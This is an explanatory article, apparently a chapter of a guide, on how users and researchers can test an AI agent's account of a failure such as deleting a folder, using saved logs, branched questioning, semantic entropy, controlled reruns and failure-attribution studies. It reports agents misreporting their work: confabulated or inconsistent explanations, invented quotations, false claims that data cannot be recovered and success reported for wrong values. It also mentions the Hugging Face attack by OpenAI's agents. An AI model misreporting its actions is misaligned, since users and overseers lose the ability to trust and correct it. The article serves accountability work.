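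Outside investigators can help if they get enough access. In August 2026, OpenAI and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, published reports on an incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI used its internal records, and METR examined the agents' actions, written reasoning and messages. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) states that OpenAI removed no information important to its conclusions except where noted, so readers can at least see where important information is missing.

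In a comment on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, one reader accused OpenAI of imposing "extremely restrictive terms" and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The reader called for investigators to have full control over what they publish and the kind of access given to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates plane crashes. The reader criticized the terms but didn't identify an error in the findings.

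According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants future investigations to go further and establish whether particular training runs reinforced the bad behavior and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months. Wijk and colleagues had spent a total of six days at OpenAI.

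## How can you check an explanation by asking again or rerunning the task?

Most people whose agent has deleted a folder can't see the developer's records or call in outside investigators, but they can still check much of what the agent tells them. The easiest checks should come first because they can save data. Rerunning the task should come last because it takes the most effort, but it is the only one of these checks that can test a claim about the cause.

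### Save the log, then try the restore

After the agent in the ten-line session deletes "invoices_tmp", the user should stop it and copy the transcript, command log and any error messages to a place the agent can't change. This is best done before asking why, because a new question can remove earlier reasoning and a long exchange may trigger compaction.

The user can next check claims about the present state. The agent wrote that the hosting company keeps deleted files for seven days. The user can check this on the company's help page and then request the files, preferably into a new folder so that a failed attempt overwrites nothing. A claim that nothing can bring the files back needs the same test. Jason Lemkin got his data back even though Replit's agent had ruled out a rollback. Documentation can also be wrong. Railway recovered a deleted volume even though the deletion was permanent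 according to its own documentation, so it is worth asking the provider's support staff before giving up.

A success message in the log does not replace checking the files. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, used simulated tasks in which agents fill in a plan, for example by choosing a meal or a venue for each slot. In 393 (37%) of the 1,074 tasks that the agents declared done, the plan contained a wrong value that a tool had confirmed as set. The tool had stored the value the agent requested, but the agent had requested the wrong one. The rate will differ elsewhere. In a second simulated environment, all 72 database changes reported as successful had taken effect.

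Telling the agent what the check found also helps if the user wants it to keep working. The researchers stopped agents that had stored a wrong value and let another model take over. When they added a note that named the error and gave the correct value, the new model got 66% of the next few slots right, compared with 51% after an empty note of the same length. When they instead rewrote the history so that the agent seemed to have stored the correct value, the share fell from 50% to 44%, so removing an error from the conversation can make later work worse while the files are still missing.

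### Ask for the line

The user can then ask the agent to quote the line in the record that supports each sentence of its explanation, and to write "no line" where there is none. The answers for the invoice session might look like this:

| Sentence in the explanation | Line the agent could quote | What the line supports |
|---|---|---|
| "I deleted invoices_tmp to free up disk space." | The user's request and the delete command | The action and its purpose |
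| "My instructions told me to ask first, and I didn't." | The system prompt | The rule; the rest of the log has to show that no question came before the command |
| "I assumed that 'tmp' meant the files were temporary." | The reasoning before the command, if it is still there | That the model wrote this reason before it acted |
| "I was rushing to finish before the backup." | Only the user's later question | Nothing about the agent |

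A line supports a reason only if it comes before the action. The remark about rushing has no support, because the word first appears after the deletion. The user should also search the saved copy for each quotation, since a model can invent one. If the agent quotes reasoning that the product hides, the user can't check the quotation and should treat it as unsupported.

This check works well for removing claims that came from the question or from general knowledge, but it can't establish a cause. Even if the sentence about "tmp" appears word for word in the reasoning, the agent might have deleted the folder without it.

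### Ask again in a separate copy

Asking again in the same conversation is a weak check because the first answer is still in the context window and influences the second. The user needs separate copies of the session that all end just before the request for an explanation. Some products let users branch a conversation or edit an earlier message, which has much the same effect. Developers can send the same saved text to the model several times. The copies should have no access to tools, so that asking about a deletion can't cause another deletion.

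In a few copies of the conversation, the user asks a neutral question, such as "What led to the command that deleted invoices_tmp?" In others, the user suggests a reason, such as "Were you rushing to finish before the backup?" or "Did you mistake the folder for a duplicate?" If the agent says it was rushing only when the question mentions it, the motive came from the user.

In another copy, you can ask a question with a false premise, such as "Why did you also delete the folder with the contracts?" If the agent explains this deletion, as ChatGPT explained its giraffe advice, it has shown that it will give reasons for something it didn't do. If it objects, it has at least compared the question with the record. That makes its account of what it did more credible, but it can object without knowing why the real deletion happened.

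The user can also give the transcript to another company's model. If that model offers the same explanation, the original agent's account is no evidence of inside knowledge, because a model without such knowledge could produce it from the transcript. An outside reader may also be more critical. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) describes an experiment in which Chen and colleagues took wrong claims from a model's own reasoning and presented the identical text as coming from a user, a tool or a memory. The models then explicitly corrected the claims 23 to 93 percentage points more often. The claims came from mathematics and logic problems, so the effect on an agent's log may be smaller. Still, it takes little effort to paste the log into a new chat and describe it as another agent's work.

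### Seven questions about one answer

A small experiment shows how much explanations can differ when only the question changes. It appears in an appendix to *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), a benchmark of filters for harmful requests.

The researchers had noticed that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could detect something in its own writing that they couldn't see. They asked the model for a short text about atomic weapons and then, in the same conversation, for a harmless story about a boy on a bicycle. They also asked for a bicycle story in a fresh conversation. When another copy of the model was asked which story seemed more threatening, it chose the one written after the weapons text, whichever story it saw first. It did so in all ten scenarios they tried. When the first text was about bananas instead of weapons, it did no better than chance.

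The researchers asked the model to explain its choice, and it cited phrases that supposedly revealed tension. They judged that every one of these phrases fit comfortably in a harmless cycling story.

They then ran a variation in which the model had to say which of two stories was an evaluation. Right after its answer, they split the conversation into seven branches and asked one question in each. They accepted the model's choice in some questions and disputed it in others. In some, they suggested that the clue was in how the story had been generated rather than in its content.

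All seven explanations were confident and coherent, but they didn't agree. When the questioner accepted the choice, the model cited literary polish and heavy-handed symbolism. When the questioner disputed it, the model used the same kind of analysis to justify the other story. When asked hypothetical questions about which story had been the real trigger, it gave new reasons that fit each hypothesis. When the questioner suggested a clue in the generation process, the model partly admitted to an intuition, then returned to its list of literary features.

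Every branch began with the same text, the same model and the same earlier answer, so lost records can't explain the differences. But Waibl and colleagues asked each question only once, so they can't say how much the explanations would have varied if they had asked the same question seven times. They call the study small and exploratory, and it covers a single model.

They also showed the model all seven explanations and asked which was the most honest. It chose the one that admitted uncertainty. That explanation may be the best of the seven, but the model's choice is weak evidence, because asking about honesty makes a modest answer more likely, just as asking a hostile question makes a confession more likely.

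### What agreement is worth

Researchers developed this kind of comparison to catch factual errors. SelfCheckGPT, which Potsawee Manakul and colleagues introduced in 2023, has a model answer the same prompt several times and flags statements that the other answers don't support. A related method, semantic entropy, groups the answers by meaning and measures how widely they spread:

entropy = −Σ p(c) × log₂ p(c)

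p(c) is the share of answers with meaning c. Suppose a user asks the invoice agent the same neutral question in ten copies. The stated cause is the name "tmp" in six answers, haste in three and an unclear instruction in one. The entropy is about 1.3 bits, and it would be 0 if all ten answers gave "tmp" as the cause.

A high level of disagreement counts against the explanation. The deletion happened once, so if the ten copies give reasons that can't all be true, most of the answers must be wrong, and their wording doesn't show which. Only conflicting reasons count, though. "The name looked temporary" and "I didn't ask first" can both be true, so a user who counted them as disagreement would reject a good account.

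A low value means much less, because all ten copies have the same parameters and read the same text, so they share any habit that produces a false explanation. For example, all ten copies of Claude could give the same false account of carrying the 1. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues, who presented semantic entropy in *Nature* in 2024, designed it to detect errors that vary by chance, and it misses errors that a model makes consistently.

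The same reasoning applies when several models agree. They learned from similar text, and "tmp" suggests the same thing to all of them.

### Rerun the task with one thing changed

To test a suspected cause, someone has to give the agent the same choice again. xAI did this in July 2025 when it ran ablations on Grok's instructions, and a user can do it on a smaller scale.

The tester first builds a safe copy of the original setup. For the invoice session, that means a test machine with folders of the same names and sizes, filled with worthless files, and a disk that is 97% full. The machine must not contain any working keys to live systems, such as the key the PocketOS agent found. A fake key is better than none, since a missing key could change what the agent does. The tester uses the same model version and settings, and decides before starting what will count as a deletion.

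Suppose the tester suspects the instruction to keep the server running, which the agent's explanation never mentioned. The tester runs the task 20 times unchanged and 20 times without that instruction. As a control, the tester also runs it 20 times with the instruction but without an unrelated one of about the same length, such as a rule about report format.

| Version of the task | Deletions in 20 runs |
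|---|---|
| Unchanged | 14 |
| Without "keep the server running" | 3 |
| Without the rule about reports | 13 |

The rate falls from 70% to 15%. Given the control, an arbitrary change to the prompt probably would not have had this effect.

Chance could produce some difference even if the instruction did nothing. Fisher's exact test measures how likely that is. There were 17 deletions in the 40 runs of the first two versions. If the instruction made no difference, those 17 would be spread over the 40 runs at random, and the probability of exactly 14 falling among the unchanged runs is:

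C(20,14) × C(20,3) ÷ C(40,17) ≈ 0.0005

C(20,14) is the number of ways to choose 14 runs out of 20. The probabilities of all splits at least this uneven, in either direction, add up to about 0.001, so chance alone would produce a split this uneven about once in a thousand experiments.

The size of the effect is less certain than its existence. With 20 runs in each group, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 25 to 73 percentage points. If the tester had run each version only ten times and seen seven deletions against four, the same test would give a p-value of about 0.37, which is very weak evidence of a difference. Someone who tests ten harmless factors separately, accepting any p-value below 0.05, has up to a 40% chance of wrongly blaming at least one.

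The result also doesn't rule out the "tmp" explanation. The agent still deleted the folder three times without the instruction, so something else is sometimes enough to cause the deletion, and the folder name is an obvious candidate. To find out, a tester would have to rename the folder in another 20 runs. The experiment does show that the agent's explanation left out a major factor.

Reruns also can't prove that the instruction caused the deletion that night, because the agent might have deleted the folder anyway. But if we assume that the instruction never prevents a deletion, we can use the rates to estimate the chance that it was needed. Of every 70 deletions with the instruction, 15 would have happened without it, so the chance is 55 ÷ 70, or about 79%.

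A user can run a version of this test on an ordinary chatbot in a few minutes. After getting a wrong answer, they can turn off the chatbot's memory, paste the same question into ten new chats, and then paste it into ten more without the sentence that seems to have caused the error.

### When nothing goes wrong

Reruns often fail to reproduce a mistake, and it is tempting to conclude that the agent is now safe. Suppose ten reruns contain no deletion. If the true rate is r, the probability of that result is (1 − r)¹⁰. This is still 5% when r is about 26%:

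(1 − 0.26)¹⁰ ≈ 0.05

An agent that deletes the folder in a quarter of all runs would still pass this test about 6% of the time, and one that deletes it in a tenth of runs would pass about 35% of the time. To bring the upper limit down to 5%, a tester needs 59 runs without a deletion. Waibl and colleagues similarly warn that any of their filters that raised no false alarms on 300 harmless prompts could still have a true false-alarm rate of up to 1.3%, by their slightly different calculation.

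If the agent never deletes anything in reruns of the unchanged task, the copy may also lack something the original had, such as an earlier message in the session or a nearly full disk. The tester then can't find out whether the suspect instruction mattered by removing it, because there are no deletions to prevent.

### Which step to suspect

The invoice session has only ten entries, but a real log may have hundreds, so the tester needs some idea of where to look. The tester can ask another model to read the log and name the step that went wrong. Researchers call this failure attribution, and models have not been very good at it.

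*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) ran the first large test, using logs of failed tasks that several agents had worked on together. Its best method named the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases but the exact step in only 14.2%. On the same logs, *DeFA* (2026) reports that a method judging one step at a time found the exact step in 22% to 27% of cases, depending on the model. It came within three steps in about 60%, which is close enough for a tester to know where to start.

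These scores depend on people having labeled the right step. *Who&When Pro* avoids that problem by creating the failures. It replayed each successful run exactly up to a certain step and injected an error there, producing 12,326 failed runs with a known faulty step.

Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, tested three models on 311 of these runs, in which an agent plays a text game in 30 steps. GPT-4.1 found the faulty step in 58.8% of them, Claude Sonnet 5 in 57.2% and o3 in 56.3%. Guessing would give about 3%. But when they removed the agent's written reasoning from the logs, the scores fell to between 11% and 15%. Many users can't see this reasoning either, because their product hides it.

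Xu and Gao also found a flaw in the benchmark. A simple program that examined the words of each step separately picked the faulty step in all 311 runs, because the injected errors had left traces in the wording. In 310 of the runs, the agent's reasoning also stopped right after the error, so the faulty step was the last one with reasoning. Models that the researchers trained on these runs learned that shortcut. They scored almost 100%, then lost 31 to 99 points when the researchers added reasoning to the later steps. The three general-purpose models hardly used the shortcut, so their scores of 56% to 59% are more believable than the near-perfect ones.

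An outside model can also be biased in the agent's favor. *Verifying the Verifiers* had models decide whether failures were caused by the agent or by a defect in the test task. The weaker models attributed failures to the task too often and gave plausible arguments in the agent's defense. In the best setup, GPT-5.2 Codex could run code in an isolated environment, and its judgments came close to those of humans, with an agreement score of 0.833, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. Other models gained less from being able to run code.

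A failure may also have no single faulty step. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) notes that some researchers consider "Which step was at fault?" a badly posed question for many failures.

### Rerunning from the middle

A model that reads a log can only judge which step looks wrong. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) instead restarts the agent from each step in turn. It keeps everything before that step unchanged, has the same model decide again, lets the run finish, and repeats this many times. If the bad outcome becomes less common, the run could still have gone differently at that point.

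Restarting an agent at an early step also gives it a new chance at every later step, so even an irrelevant early step seems to matter. Shah therefore looks for the latest step at which deciding again still makes a clear difference to the outcome, which is settled after that point.

Suppose that in the invoice session, 14 of 20 runs end in a deletion when the agent restarts before it lists the folders, and 14 of 20 also do when it restarts just before the reasoning about "tmp". When that reasoning stays in place and the agent only has to write the next command, all 20 runs end in a deletion. In that case, the agent was committed to the deletion once it had written that the folder was safe to remove, and the delete command only carried out that decision. This would support the agent's own explanation about "tmp" better than any number of repeated questions. It would also be consistent with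 the earlier result, since the instruction to keep the server running may have made that reasoning more likely.

When a failure needs two bad steps, correcting either one prevents it, so each seems fully responsible. For these cases, Shah calculates Shapley values, a measure from game theory that averages a step's contribution over all combinations of the other steps. In a constructed test with two such steps and an irrelevant third, the two steps received 0.44 and 0.45, and the third received about 0.

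Those results come from artificial cases in which Shah had planted the cause. They show that the calculation works, but not how well it would do on a real agent's failure.

*CausalFlow* (2026) has a model write several corrected versions of a step and counts the step as responsible if any of them turns the failure into a success. This is useful for finding a repair, but it can count too many steps as responsible, because a clever enough correction late in a run might make up for a much earlier mistake.

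### A proposed standard of proof

In November 2026, Pakhomov and Nijkamp proposed making such experiments the standard for claims that an agent failed because of something in its history. Anyone making such a claim should freeze the agent mid-task, change only that part of the history, and let it continue. A method that doesn't include this experiment would need to have been shown to work on cases where someone ran the experiment.

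They argue that a person or model reading a finished log can't tell a cause from something that was merely present. In their example, a collection of attacks on agents, about 85% of the agents' unsafe actions followed malicious text that arrived through an outside service. About 85% of the test cases used that route, so the figure doesn't show that outside services are especially dangerous. Similarly, a company that finds "tmp" in the names of nine out of ten deleted folders needs to know how common "tmp" is among all its folders before treating the name as a cause.

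They also require the tester to measure whether the restored copy behaves like the original, which earlier methods, including Shah's, had not done. In their test, they saved 24 moments from simulated tasks in which tools sometimes failed at random. The saved copies were identical by every check the researchers had, and restored copies always behaved the same as one another. But the restored copies differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved copies had left out the position of the random number generator. Once the researchers saved that too, all 24 matched.

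Agreement among copies was misleading here because all of them lacked the same thing, and agreement among explanations can mislead for much the same reason. The practical damage may have been small, though. The final result of the task never differed, and no language model took part in this test. A tester who compares rates over many runs doesn't need each run to repeat the original exactly, as long as the copy doesn't change how likely deletions are.

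Pakhomov and Nijkamp say that neither of their own measurements meets this demanding standard, and a user with one deleted folder will rarely be able to meet it either. It is still a fair test of how strongly to word a conclusion. Without a rerun, the user can conclude only that the agent may have mistaken the folder for temporary files.

### What a rerun can't bring back

The model may have changed since the failure, because providers update their products and retire old versions. A rerun with a different model tests that model's tendencies, so the tester should note the exact version in the log and request the same one.

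Even the same version of a model may not give the same output twice. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests to a model on another company's servers, none of the four calls they could compare matched, while all 34 did on a server they controlled. Four calls are a small sample, but they illustrate why a single rerun of a commercial product proves little.

Users of commercial products also can't remove instructions that are hidden from them. If the developer's system prompt tells the agent to finish tasks without asking too many questions, the user won't find that cause by varying the request or the folder names. Only the developer, or a customer who writes the system prompt, can test whether that instruction caused the agent's behavior.

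The invoice experiment and its control took 60 runs, and restarting a session 20 times from each of ten steps would take 200. Doing that many runs is reasonable for a company whose agents handle customer data, but hard to justify for someone who has already recovered the files.

If an agent sent an email or issued a refund, the tester can't restore the original situation, and nobody should repeat the action to see whether it happens again. Testers can replace the real tools with imitations that return the recorded results, and Shah's demonstrations use simulated tools for this reason. But the recordings don't cover anything new the agent does. If it asks the user for permission only in the rerun, the log contains no reply, and the tester has to invent one.
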